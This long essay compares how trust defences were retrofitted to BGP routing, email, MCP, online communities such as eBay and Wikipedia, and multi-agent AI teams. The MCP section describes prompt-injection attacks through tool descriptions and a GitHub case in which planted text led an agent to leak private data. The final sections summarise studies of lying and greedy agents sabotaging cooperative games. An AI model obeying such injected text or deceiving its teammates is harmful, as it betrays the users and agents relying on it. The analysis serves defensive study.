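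Adoption of the signed statements has grown quickly. The Internet Society's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* reported that they first covered most IPv4 routes in May 2024. By 29 June 2026 they covered 67.43% of all announced blocks, according to a count by the carrier Hurricane Electric in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026). Counts vary with the method and the observer's position. A report on RIPE's *routing-wg* mailing list, based on the routes one router in Japan received in October 2026, found that they covered 55% of IPv4 blocks.

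Fewer networks discard invalid routes. In February 2026, APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reported that 26.6% of measurement points worldwide were behind such filtering. A study of more than 28,000 networks, which Servillo and colleagues cite, found that 36.2% did no filtering and only 12.3% had full protection. These figures understate the protection, because many of the largest carriers filter. The network-monitoring company Kentik reports in *China Rolls out the ROAs* that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the Internet.

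### Forged senders in email

The standard for sending email dates from 1982. Under it, the sending computer states who a message is from, and the receiving computer takes its word, much as a post office accepts any return address on an envelope. This made it easy to set up a mail server, and later made it easy to send spam and to impersonate banks. Engineers responded with three checks, each of which uses records that the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publishes:

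- SPF, first standardised in 2006, lists the servers that may send mail for the domain.
- DKIM, from 2007, adds a signature to the message, which the receiver checks with a published key.
- DMARC, from 2012, requires the domain that passed one of those checks to match the one in the "From" line that people see. It also lets the owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

None of these checks shows that a message is honest. A fraudster can register a domain that looks like a bank's and pass all three.

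Strict checks also blocked legitimate mail. In 2014, Yahoo asked other providers to reject any message from a Yahoo address that failed DMARC, which immediately caused trouble for mailing lists. A list sends out copies of a member's message from its own server, often after adding a footer or changing the subject line. The server is not one that Yahoo listed, and the changes invalidate the signature, so both checks fail even though the member wrote the message. Receiving providers bounced the copies, and some lists then removed the members whose copies had bounced. Many lists now put their own address in the "From" line, which makes it harder to see who wrote a message and to reply privately.

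Most senders had little reason to set up these checks until February 2024, when Google and Yahoo began to require all three from bulk senders. Google defined these as senders of about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Microsoft introduced a similar rule for Outlook.com in May 2025. These companies host so many mailboxes that a business can hardly risk having them reject its mail. They still let a sender set its DMARC policy to request no action when a message fails, so it can comply while doing little to protect its own name.

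### Why retrofits are slow

Early adopters of a retrofit often gain little. A domain owner who publishes a DMARC policy benefits only if receivers check it, and when a network discards invalid routes, much of the benefit goes to the holders of the addresses. Servillo and colleagues describe this as a problem of individual costs and collective benefits. APNIC explains that network operators tend to publish route authorizations first, because this is easy and carries little risk, and put off filtering for fear of discarding legitimate traffic.

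BGPsec shows how little protection a protocol can give early in its adoption. The routes in the count from Japan cross just under five networks on average, and all of those networks must take part or the signatures are lost. If half of all networks adopted BGPsec at random, only about 3% of five-network paths would be fully protected. At 90% adoption, the figure would be 59%. In contrast, when a single large carrier uses origin validation to discard invalid routes, it immediately protects many networks that get their routes through it. This largely explains why origin validation spread and BGPsec did not, though BGPsec verifies much more.

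Old systems also have to keep working during the change. A third of routes lack an authorization, so a network can't reject every route without one, and the addresses on those routes remain as easy to hijack as before. Mail providers likewise can't reject all unauthenticated mail, because some of it comes from old but legitimate servers.

Mistakes in the protection can also be as harmful as the problem it prevents. Kentik reports that North Korea lost its Internet connection when someone misconfigured the authorization for the country's four blocks of addresses. A network that didn't check authorizations would have continued to deliver the country's traffic.

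A few large organisations can speed up adoption considerably. Between April and July 2026, China's national registry published authorizations for the country's biggest providers, and coverage there rose from 4% to 81%. *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) estimated that ten organisations could raise worldwide coverage by 7%, and that 47% of the IPv4 blocks still without authorizations needed very little technical work. Much of the delay therefore comes from incentives and organisation. Servillo and colleagues add that the computation required, still a major obstacle in 2011, no longer is one, but that managing all the records remains a burden for small networks.

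### Being liberal in what one accepts

Internet engineers also had a rule of thumb that made some problems harder to notice. In the 1980 specification of TCP, its editor Jon Postel told programmers to "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others". If a message was slightly wrong but its meaning was clear, the receiver should process it anyway. This helped programs by different authors work together when specifications were vague and corrections took months to reach everyone.

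Postel's rule asked receivers to tolerate badly formatted messages, not to believe false claims. A receiver can accept a malformed message and still require proof of who sent it. The 1989 standard for Internet computers repeated the rule and also told programmers to assume that the network was full of malevolent entities sending the most damaging packets they could devise. But many programmers remembered the advice about tolerance better than the warning about attackers.

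Martin Thomson and David Schinazi revised the advice in RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, which the Internet Architecture Board published in 2023. They argued that tolerance makes protocols decay. If receivers accept a faulty message, the sender's programmers never learn of the fault. Other people come to depend on the fault, and anyone writing a new program has to accept it too. Eventually the written standard no longer describes what works, and tightening it would cut off people who have done nothing wrong. Thomson and Schinazi recommended that people keep maintaining protocols after publication, and that receivers often reject faulty messages so that someone notices and fixes the sender. They accepted that tolerance can still be useful temporarily, especially where a specification is unclear.

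Clark had noticed the same effect. In his 2013 commentary, he wrote that the Internet's recovery mechanisms were good enough to "recover" from programmers' errors as well as from failures, so the only symptom was poor performance. The designers had provided no way to report that a recovery was happening, and it wasn't clear who should have received such a report.

Rejecting faulty messages can also go wrong. On 20 May 2025, a network in the Asia-Pacific region announced a route with a corrupted optional field. Servillo and colleagues describe how routers from different makers reacted. Those from Cisco and Nokia discarded the faulty field and carried on, as a BGP standard from 2015 recommends. Juniper's passed the message along intact. Arista's closed the connection on which the message had arrived, which forced their neighbours to find other routes. Within ten seconds, the world's routers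 had exchanged more than 150,000 updates, and connections were dropping at companies including Starlink and Disney. The tolerant routers had passed the fault to strict ones, whose reaction caused most of the disruption. A receiver that shuts down a connection over one bad field lets any distant stranger shut that connection down, so the safest response was to discard the field and keep the connection.

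### The Model Context Protocol

The designers of new protocols for AI systems had this history to learn from. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to tools such as calendars, databases and mailboxes. A program called a server offers the tools and describes each one in ordinary language. The AI application passes these descriptions to its model, which decides which tools to use and when. The model also reads whatever the server returns.

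The specification for the first version said that authentication was not yet part of the core protocol and that developers could arrange their own. It also told them to get users' consent before running tools or sharing data, but said the protocol could not enforce this. Leaving out authentication was partly understandable, because many early servers ran on the user's own computer and were started by the application that used them. The omission mattered much more once people put servers on the open Internet. In July 2025 the security company Knostic found 1,862 servers that anyone could reach. It tested 119 of them, and all 119 listed their tools without requiring authentication.

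By then the designers had begun to add protection. *What's New in MCP 2025*, by AI Large Model Application Practice, describes the March 2025 version, which introduced an optional framework based on OAuth 2.1. OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to an account through a token, without sharing the password.

According to the change list of the Model Context Protocol (2025), the June version required applications to state which server a token was for, to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. Lowe repaired the login protocol in a similar way, by naming the intended party. The June version also separated the server that offers tools from the one that issues tokens, and came with a page of security advice. In November 2025, the designers let applications ask for further permissions step by step instead of all at once.

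Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, called the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol the biggest update since launch. According to its change list (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the designers removed the opening handshake and the sessions that had linked one request to the next. Each request now carries its own protocol version and a list of what the application can do, and applications should identify themselves in every request. The protocol's official blog also lists "authorization hardening" among the changes.

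MCP had a standard way to authorize callers within about four months, while email went 24 years before SPF. MCP's designers have also been willing to break compatibility. They added a way of bundling requests in March 2025 and removed it in June, and in 2026 they replaced the way every connection began. BGP's maintainers could not make such changes across 80,000 networks, and MCP's designers may lose the freedom to make them as more companies come to depend on old servers.

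But tokens establish only who is calling and what they may use. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that a server could hide instructions in a tool's description, where the model would read them but the user usually wouldn't. The server could also change a description after the user had approved the tool, or use it to influence how the model used other servers' tools. These are forms of prompt injection, and a correctly authenticated server can carry them out.

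An attack can work even when the server is honest. The following month, Invariant Labs demonstrated one through the official server for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. A stranger's text in a public project led an AI agent to reveal material from its user's private projects. The user had authorized the agent, and the server had returned the text accurately. As with a forged route that passes origin validation, every check succeeded, but none of them covered the harmful part.

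Some parts of MCP therefore pass the separability test much better than others. The designers could add tokens without changing how a model uses a tool. Free-form descriptions are harder to protect because they let a model use a tool it has never seen before. An application could show users the full description and ask again whenever it changed, which would put little burden on honest servers. That would stop a server from quietly altering a tool, but it would not help with the stranger's text on GitHub, since an assistant that reads messages for its user has to read what strangers write.

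## Online communities where anyone can join

Like an assistant that reads strangers' messages, an online community can't tell in advance which strangers mean harm. It still needs strangers to replace the members who keep leaving. Members who have been harmed start to check, delay or distrust people they don't know, and honest newcomers bear most of the burden.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells a news report about a support group for some 400 parents of premature babies. For months the parents corresponded with a girl who called herself Kim and said she was 15, but her story turned out to be a fraud. Many parents stopped posting. The group then asked people to prove to a coordinator that they had a premature child, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

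### Why newcomers pay for other people's cheating

Friedman and Resnick asked whether a community could avoid this loss. In their model, members meet in random pairs each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. Both score 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each round some members leave and an equal number join. Everyone can look up the past moves made under any name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

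If people had to keep their names, the community could cooperate almost fully. Members would defect against anyone who had broken the rules in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else, including newcomers. This strategy fails when members can change names freely, because a cheater can return under a new name and pass as a newcomer.

A harsher rule, under which everyone defects forever after a single defection, would in theory still protect newcomers, because nobody would dare to cheat. But one typing mistake would then end all cooperation, and in a large community somebody makes a mistake almost every round. A malicious member could also end cooperation deliberately, for fun.

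The remaining option is to make a new name worth less than an old one. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". Newcomers cooperate with established members, who sometimes defect against them. Suppose a community has 1,000 members, and 100 leave and 100 join each round:

1. A member who cheats another established member gains 1 point. To deter her, starting again under a new name must cost her at least 1 point on average.
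2. She has a 90% chance of still being around next round, so a newcomer's first round must be worth about 1.11 points less than an established member's round.
3. Established members create that gap by defecting in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. Newcomers then average −0.05 and established members 1.06.
4. About 90 of the 100 newcomers meet an established member, and about 53 of those meetings end in a defection. Each one costs the newcomer 2 points and gives the other person 1, so the community loses 53 of the 1,000 points it could have had.

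If a share α of members leaves each round, the loss is α/(2 − α) of the total. That is 5.3% in this example, where a tenth leave, and would be 11% if a fifth left. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large community where mistakes are rare but do happen. Any stable arrangement must leave newcomers worse off by enough to deter cheating, and the least wasteful way is to let established members take from them, because half of what a newcomer loses then goes to an established member.

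The only deliberate cheating in this example is the collection of dues. The community loses the 5.3% because people could cheat and start again, and the loss remains even as mistakes become very rare. So the possibility of abuse is enough to change the best cooperative design from trusting newcomers to distrusting them. Real communities collect dues too. Some eBay sellers shipped to established buyers at once but waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear. People who traded playing cards online expected the newcomer to send the first card.

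An entry fee could replace the dues without any loss of cooperation, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would also keep out poorer honest people. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person one name per community that couldn't be replaced. An intermediary would check who the applicant was, then sign her chosen pseudonym without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. She would stay anonymous but couldn't start again under a new name. With that defence in place, members could trust newcomers from the first round, and the design that was best among honest people would be best again. Cooperation could then be designed separately from the defence, but only if someone can run the register.

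### One person with many names

A cheat who can replace her name can also use several names at once. Multiple accounts or names secretly run by one party are called Sybil identities. They matter most where a system relies on the number of participants, for example when it counts votes or stores copies of a file on several computers in case one fails. If one person controls all of those computers, the extra copies don't protect the file from her.

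Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, examined whether a network could exclude such identities without a central authority. He made the conditions generous. Every message arrives, and the encryption works. Even so, a stranger can show that two names belong to two parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one ordinary computer needs for one. Douceur found four ways around such tests:

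- An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 50 members.
- If the tests happen at different times, one computer can take them one after another under as many names as it likes.
- If members accept anyone whom ten others vouch for, an attacker who gets ten names accepted can vouch for any number of further ones.
- If 1,000 honest members don't coordinate when they run their tests, and ten vouchers are enough, even the weakest attacker can obtain 100 names by presenting a different one to each group of ten.

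To exclude Sybil identities, everyone would need nearly equal resources and would have to test everyone else at the same moment. Any system of vouching would also have to require more vouchers than the network has faulty or hostile members. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network. He also noticed that some systems had an unacknowledged central authority. For example, a network that identifies its members by their Internet addresses depends on whoever hands out the addresses.

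A community may be able to tolerate a few false names. If a system can withstand bad behaviour from a third of its names and each attacker can hold ten names, it can withstand attackers making up one-thirtieth of its participants. But the better solutions mostly require a register. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers on the problem and found that about half either proposed certification or offered no solution. Certification also has drawbacks for honest people. Friedman and Resnick point out that a support forum for people with AIDS could not function without some guarantee of anonymity, and its members may not trust an intermediary to keep their names secret.

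### Ratings that people were afraid to give

eBay gave its members a reason to keep their names by attaching a public record to each one. After a sale, the buyer and the seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative, and the rating appeared immediately. The buyer usually pays before the seller ships, so buyers depend on the record more. But many members both buy and sell, and a bad rating can hurt them in either role.

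Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, analysed about 700,000 sales from 2006 and 2007 in seven countries. Buyers and sellers each left a rating about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have left ratings in 49% of sales, but both did in 64%. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. In sales where both sides left a bad rating, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who responded to a negative rating with one of their own typically did so within a day.

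A sale that goes wrong can annoy both sides, so not every pair of bad ratings involved revenge. Such pairs were also rare, occurring in about 1% of the sales in which both sides left a rating. The greater harm came from buyers who kept quiet because they feared a bad rating in return. Two-thirds of rated members had a perfect record, although Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that 21% of sales left the buyer at least mildly dissatisfied.

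The exchange of ratings was also partly cooperative. Sellers often promised a good rating in return for one, which added many successful sales to the record. Ending all such exchanges might have left eBay with too few ratings.

In spring 2007, eBay kept the old system and added detailed seller ratings. Only buyers could give these, scoring sellers from one to five stars on matters such as the accuracy of the description. Sellers saw only averages, so they couldn't tell who had marked them down. About 15% of the buyers who gave the lowest detailed ratings still left a positive public one. They had good reason to be careful, since sellers retaliated against only 0.4% of them, compared with 47% of the buyers who gave equally low detailed ratings but left a negative public one.

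Bolton and colleagues, who advised eBay on the reform, also tested it in a laboratory. They had 192 students trade for 60 rounds under one of three rating systems. In each trade, three buyers bid, and the seller took the winner's money and then chose how much of the promised quality to deliver. In the "blind" system, neither side could see the other's rating before giving its own. A seller's score was the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones.

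| Rating system | Buyers who left a rating | Sellers who left a rating | Change in efficiency | Lowest score at which trusting the seller paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, both ways | 80% | 60% | (baseline) | 6 |
| Blind, both ways | 68% | 34% | +16%, possibly chance | 1 |
| Public, plus detailed seller ratings | 77% | 57% | +27% | 1 |

Under the old system, the students realised only 47% of the value they could have created. As the last column shows, a new seller under that system needed a score of six before a stranger had good reason to buy, but under either reform a score of one was enough. Better information about established sellers therefore made it easier for honest beginners to get started.

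Buyers could not cheat in the experiment because the winning bid went to the seller automatically, so it could not show how buyers would use a rating that sellers were unable to answer. eBay soon moved much further towards such ratings. From May 2008, sellers could leave buyers only a positive rating or none. eBay's *Upcoming Changes to Feedback* (2008) explained that buyers feared retaliation, and that those who got negative ratings became less active, which hurt sellers too.

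The new rule also took away a defence for honest sellers, who could no longer use ratings to warn each other about bad buyers. It made extortion easier too, since a buyer could threaten a bad rating unless the seller gave them something extra. eBay responded by making buyers wait seven days before giving a bad rating to an established high-volume seller. It also let sellers block buyers with a recent record of not paying, and deleted the bad ratings left by any member it suspended. Finally, it stopped letting buyers and sellers withdraw ratings by agreement, because a buyer could post a bad rating and then offer to remove it in return for a favour.

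Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in Anonymous Markets*, followed nearly 15,000 eBay users who had been selling in May 2007. They used the anonymous detailed ratings because fear of retaliation should not have affected these before or after the 2008 rule. After the rule, the average rose by about 0.06 stars from 4.71. Sellers with below-median ratings gained 0.09 and the others 0.03. Poorly rated sellers did not leave in greater numbers, so Klein and colleagues concluded that these sellers had started to treat buyers better.

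That is probably right, though the study had no comparison group of sellers unaffected by the rule. Some sellers with low ratings had simply been unlucky and would have improved anyway, which may explain part of their larger gain. The timing supports the conclusion, because the average had barely moved before May 2008 and started to climb right afterwards.

### How Wikipedia stayed open

Wikipedia trusts strangers more than eBay does, since anyone can edit most of its pages. Under its "assume good faith" guideline, editors should assume that people are not deliberately trying to hurt the project, "even when their actions are harmful". According to the guideline, a project like Wikipedia "would be doomed from the beginning" if most people did not want to help.

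This assumption of good faith concerns people's motives, and editors can still check their work. The software keeps every earlier version of a page, so any editor can undo, or "revert", a change. An editor can remove in seconds the insults that a vandal may have spent ten minutes adding. Wikipedia can therefore publish edits before checking them, without first deciding whom to trust. Few of the systems in earlier sections had this option. A bank can't count on recovering the £1,000 that Charlie moved out of Alice's account, and nobody can make a stranger forget a private file after reading it.

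The arrangement worked well. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) describes how Wikipedia grew from hundreds of active editors in 2001 to 56,400 in March 2007. The share of sampled newcomers who were vandalising or joking also rose, from about 8% in early 2005 to 20% a year later. In 2006 a coordinated group added the cartoon character Squidward to articles across the site, and an administrator called Tawker wrote a bot that recognised such edits by simple patterns in the text. By 2012 ClueBot NG, a bot that used machine learning, was reverting more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, usually within about five seconds.

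Bots could catch only the most blatant cases, so volunteers wrote tools to speed up human checking. Huggle shows suspicious edits one after another and lets the user approve or reject each with a click. Twinkle adds buttons to Wikipedia's ordinary website for reverting edits and sending ready-made warnings. Studies from 2007 found that readers were exposed to vandalism for less and less time. Like email spam filters, the tools spared people much dull work, and Wikipedia could stay open to anyone.

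Even when editors undo a libelous edit quickly, readers may see and repeat the libel before it is removed. After some prominent cases, Wikipedia told editors to delete poorly sourced claims about living people immediately, without discussion. Wikipedia had plenty of contributors at the time, so losing a few good edits seemed acceptable.

### What happened to the good newcomers

The number of active Wikipedia editors began to fall in 2007. Halfaker and colleagues wanted to know whether Wikipedia was attracting worse newcomers or treating good ones worse. They drew a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Wikipedia volunteers judged each newcomer's first editing session without seeing when it had taken place. They counted newcomers as desirable if they were contributing something valuable or at least trying to. Of the individual ratings of whether a newcomer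 was desirable, 93.6% agreed with the group.

The quality of newcomers could not explain the decline. After the drop in 2005, about four in five were still desirable, but their treatment had changed. The share of desirable newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% in early 2006 to 18.2% a year later. Over the same year, the share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%, and it did not recover.

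Halfaker and colleagues also found that desirable newcomers were less likely to stay if their first work was reverted or deleted. They were even less likely to stay if the revert was made with a tool, though this result only just reached statistical significance. By 2010, tools accounted for about 40% of the reverts that desirable newcomers received.

Researchers suspected that impersonal treatment of newcomers was part of the problem. By mid-2008, three-quarters of new users received their first message from a bot or through a tool. By custom, a Wikipedia editor whose edit was reverted should raise the matter on the article's discussion page, and the editor who reverted it would answer there. Editors who reverted by hand answered new users 67% of the time in 2005 and 56% in 2010. Editors who used the tool Twinkle answered 53% of the time, and those who used another tool, Huggle, answered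 7% of the time. More than 900 newcomers tried to start a discussion after a bot had reverted them, but no major bot could reply.

Newcomers also found it harder to change the rules that editors were enforcing against them. Wikipedians accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006. In 2011 they received only 16 proposals. Edits to existing policies became more likely to fail too, especially when newer editors made them.

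The study is good evidence that Wikipedia became less welcoming, but weaker evidence of how much the defences contributed to the decline. It was observational, and people whose first edits are poor may be less committed to begin with. The samples were also small. Each half-year had about 80 desirable newcomers, and the number who survived fell from roughly 21 in one sample to 9 in the next.

A rough calculation suggests that reverts alone can't account for most of the loss. If 800 of 1,000 newcomers are desirable, 205 of those 800 would stay at the early 2006 rate and 94 at the rate a year later, a loss of 111. The rise in reverts affects about 97 of the 800. If 25.6% of those would otherwise have stayed, and all of them left because of the revert, the loss would be 25 people. It would be higher if the tools hit the keenest beginners more often, since they make more edits that can be reverted.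 Still, much of the loss probably came from other things, such as deleted articles, form-letter warnings and the longer rulebook, or from changes outside Wikipedia. This fits Halfaker and colleagues' finding that later newcomers stayed less often even after allowing for how others had treated their edits.

Halfaker and colleagues rejected the idea that Wikipedia needed fewer editors because it was finished, noting that only 0.36% of articles had a "good" rating and that many of the most important ones were still poor. Another possible explanation is Facebook, which became hugely popular at about the time the decline began. The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, notes that other wikis peaked later and suggests that such communities go through a life cycle driven by internal forces. If so, neither Facebook nor any particular tool on the English Wikipedia explains the decline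 well. Growing communities may all come to defend what they have built, and become harder to join as a result.

### Attempts at repair

Editors and researchers have since tried to keep the protection while treating beginners better. In 2012 Wikipedia opened the Teahouse, a page where experienced editors answer newcomers' questions. In a controlled experiment published in 2018, Jonathan Morgan and Aaron Halfaker found that newcomers invited to the Teahouse were more likely to stay than those who were not. This is stronger evidence than the earlier study's that the way newcomers are received affects whether they stay. In 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, launched a scoring service called ORES, which estimates separately whether an edit does damage and whether its author meant well. A tool can use these estimates to remove a damaging edit and still send a well-meaning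 beginner to someone who will help.

Language models have made checking harder, because a person can now produce a plausible false paragraph in seconds, while an editor may need an hour to check its sources. Defenders no longer have the advantage in effort that they had against Squidward. In August 2025 the English Wikipedia began letting editors nominate suspected AI-written articles for rapid deletion. In March 2026 it banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, except to copyedit one's own text or to translate. These rules may save editors time, but they could also bring suspicion on beginners who write stiff, formal prose.

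### Judging a defence by more than the attacks it stops

Wikipedia's open editing survived the arrival of vandals because people could add protection later without requiring everyone to register first. In that respect, its cooperative design could be separated from its defences. However, the defences still affected how well honest people worked together. Volunteers wrote Huggle to remove bad edits quickly, and it did. But a count of removed vandalism leaves out beginners who asked why their edits had been removed and got no answer, just as a count of blocked attacks on a chatbot leaves out the harmless requests it refused.

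A team that also wanted to keep newcomers might have built a different tool. Huggle and Twinkle users were both fighting vandalism, but Huggle users answered 7% of newcomers and Twinkle users answered 53%. Some of that gap may be because Huggle users handled cruder edits, but the software also mattered, since Huggle's makers had designed it for moving on to the next case as fast as possible. Adding a reply box or a third choice between approving and rejecting would have slowed its users down. Whether that was worthwhile depended on how much Wikipedia needed new editors, which specialists in vandalism could not determine from their own figures.

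eBay could correct its rating system in 2007 by adding a private channel and leaving the rest alone, and Wikipedia can restore a good paragraph that someone has wrongly removed. Getting back the person who wrote it is much harder, because most newcomers who leave never explain why.

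## Teams of AI agents with a hostile member

Members of a team that acts together often can't undo a hostile member's damage the way a Wikipedia editor can undo vandalism, because the result depends on what everyone does at the same moment. If one of four fishing crews empties a lake, the other three cannot put the fish back. Researchers have tested what happens when one member of a team of AI agents works against the rest. They often call such a member a Byzantine participant, meaning one that may behave in any way, including lying to harm the others.

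### Teams trained to play games

Early experiments used small neural networks that learned a game together by trial and error. In 2020 Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues published *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, in which a team of agents fought battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controlled one unit, and the team shared one reward. The researchers proposed that this kind of training makes a compromised member more damaging, because the agents learn to rely on each other.

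The attack changed only what one agent saw. A separately trained program found which of that agent's moves would hurt the team most, and the attack then altered the agent's observations so that the agent chose those moves. The team's average reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate fell from 98.9% to zero.

One compromised member was therefore enough to lose every battle, but reliance was less clearly the reason. In a close battle, a unit that keeps making bad moves might lose the game however its teammates were trained. Attacking a team whose members had trained independently would help distinguish the two explanations.

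Three years later, Li, Guo and colleagues trained teams to expect a traitor. Their paper, *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, treats each agent as having a hidden type, loyal or hostile. During training, an adversary sometimes takes over one agent and learns to make the team fail. The others aren't told which one, so they learn to estimate each teammate's type from its behaviour and act on that estimate. The method, called EIR-MAPPO, held up better against traitors than earlier methods. When every member was loyal, teams trained with it cooperated about as well as teams trained in the usual ways.

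So resistance to traitors doesn't have to make a team worse at cooperating. But the protection came from changing how the agents learned to cooperate, and as with Lowe's repair of the login protocol, a designer who expected only loyal members would have had no reason to make that change. Adding this resistance to a finished team would probably have required more training. These traitors could only make moves in a game, and a traitor who can talk has many more options.

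### One liar in a stag hunt

Agents built on language models usually join a team without training for it, and they coordinate in ordinary language. Several models that debate a question often answer it better than one model alone. However, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, point out that these gains depend on a rarely questioned assumption that every participant is honest.

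In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) tested how one liar affects a team playing a game called the stag hunt. Each of four players chooses to hunt stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, each scores 10. A player who hunts hare scores 3 whatever the others do, and a player who hunts stag while anyone else hunts hare scores 0. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by switching to hare when the others all hunt stag, so the only good reason to hunt hare is doubt about the others. Hunting stag has the higher expected score if the chance that the other three will all hunt stag is above 30%.

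Before each choice, every player broadcasts one non-binding word. A game lasts five rounds, and players can see all the earlier words, choices and scores. El Mir and colleagues ran 720 games using Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their main line-up had four players, one each running Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. With no hostile member, all four hunted stag in 77% of rounds, and players averaged 8.0 points a round.

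The hostile member was a fixed script that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare. Success required all four members to hunt stag, so the team failed every time, whatever the models did. In the first round, 98% of the honest members hunted stag. In the second, after they had seen the lie, 43% still did, and the figure stayed between 27% and 43% for the rest of the game. These percentages come from 20 games with one line-up.

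The models differed sharply, which the average doesn't show. In every game, Mixtral and DeepSeek switched permanently to hare after the first betrayal. Qwen did so in 2 of 15 games and Llama in 3 of 13. The models that stopped cooperating averaged 2.42 points a round, compared with 0.45 for those that kept trying to cooperate.

This gap is mostly the same fact in different units, not a separate measure of the harm. Hunting stag always scored zero in these games, so a player's average score was 3 points times the share of rounds in which it hunted hare. A player that hunted stag once and then hare four times would average 2.4 points.

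The models that persisted had been told that their sole objective was to maximise their personal score, so they were not being generous. In one game, after four betrayals in a row, Qwen reasoned that the repeated cooperative words "might indicate a growing trust among the players". It had noticed that one player kept hunting hare, but gave more weight to what the players said than to what they had done.

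Persistence would have been a better policy against a less consistent enemy. In another set of games, the hostile member still promised to hunt stag every time but broke the promise at random in half the rounds. If all three honest players had kept hunting stag, they would have averaged 5 points, well above the 3 points for hare. Instead, some persisted and others gave up, and the honest players averaged 2.37, less than if all three had hunted stag or all three had hunted hare. The hostile member did slightly better, at 2.64, but would have scored more by hunting hare every time. As with forgiveness in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the right amount of patience depends on the adversary, but here it also depends on whether one's teammates are equally patient.

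### Whether an agent can ignore a liar

These games test the suggestion by Dafoe and colleagues that an agent can simply ignore harmful cheap talk. The messages are valuable among honest players. In the experiment that El Mir and colleagues were following up, a single broadcast word had raised cooperation in the same game from 0% to 96.7%.

Players who could send messages averaged 8.0 when nobody lied, but honest players averaged only 1.5 when the team had one liar. Suppose that players who can't communicate all hunt hare and score 3 each. Honest players with a liar on their team would then do better without messages, but allowing messages would still raise honest players' average score unless more than about three-quarters of teams contained a liar. This comparison is rough, because El Mir and colleagues didn't run any games without messages and always used the same simple script for the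 hostile member.

An agent that stopped listening after the first lie would lose only the first round. Mixtral and DeepSeek behaved much like this, but Qwen and Llama did not. A developer who adds a channel therefore can't assume that a model will stop listening when that would be best, just because it can. Even the wary models nearly always trusted everyone until the first lie.

Making agents more suspicious in advance can also reduce cooperation when no member is hostile. In games without a hostile member, El Mir and colleagues arranged four players in a ring, so that each saw messages from only two neighbours. When they told the players that other messages were hidden, all four hunted stag (the cooperative choice) in just 5% of rounds. When they hid the same messages without mentioning it, all four hunted stag every time. El Mir and colleagues conclude that players cooperated less because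 they knew something was hidden, not because they lacked the information.

But the prompts also differed in other ways. The one that mentioned hidden messages also asked players to consider whether it was "safe to cooperate", which is a leading question. The other prompt didn't say how many players there were, and this seems to have mattered too. When players could see every message, success was 77% with the number and 100% without it. So we can't tell from the experiment which words reduced cooperation. But someone trying to protect a team might easily add such a warning to every agent's instructions, and in this game that would have ended almost all cooperation among honest members.

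### A shared stock and a greedy member

In the stag hunt, one defector makes success impossible. A game in which honest members can still limit the damage is a better test of how well they cope. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses one such game, GovSim, to study hostile members. Four agents share a stock of fish, a pasture or a limit on pollution. In each round, they discuss in ordinary language how much to take, and then each agent decides. The resource lasts if they hold back and collapses if they take too much. A full game has 12 rounds.

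One of the four agents was uncooperative in one of six ways: taking too much, making false promises, threatening the others, punishing rule-breakers whatever the consequences, grabbing a large share before anyone else, or hoarding in fear that the others would. Kulshreshtha and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write five plans for this agent and reject any that did not fit the rules or the intended behaviour. Claude then picked the plan that scored highest on criteria including gain and persuasiveness, and revised it after each round.

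| Model playing the game | Average rounds survived, all cooperative | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Average rounds survived, one hostile member | Runs that lasted 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 100% | 6.0 | 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 100% | 5.2 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 80% | 3.5 | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 20% | 2.0 | 0% |
| Mistral-Large | 6.7 | 33% | 4.6 | 20% |
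| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 | 0% |

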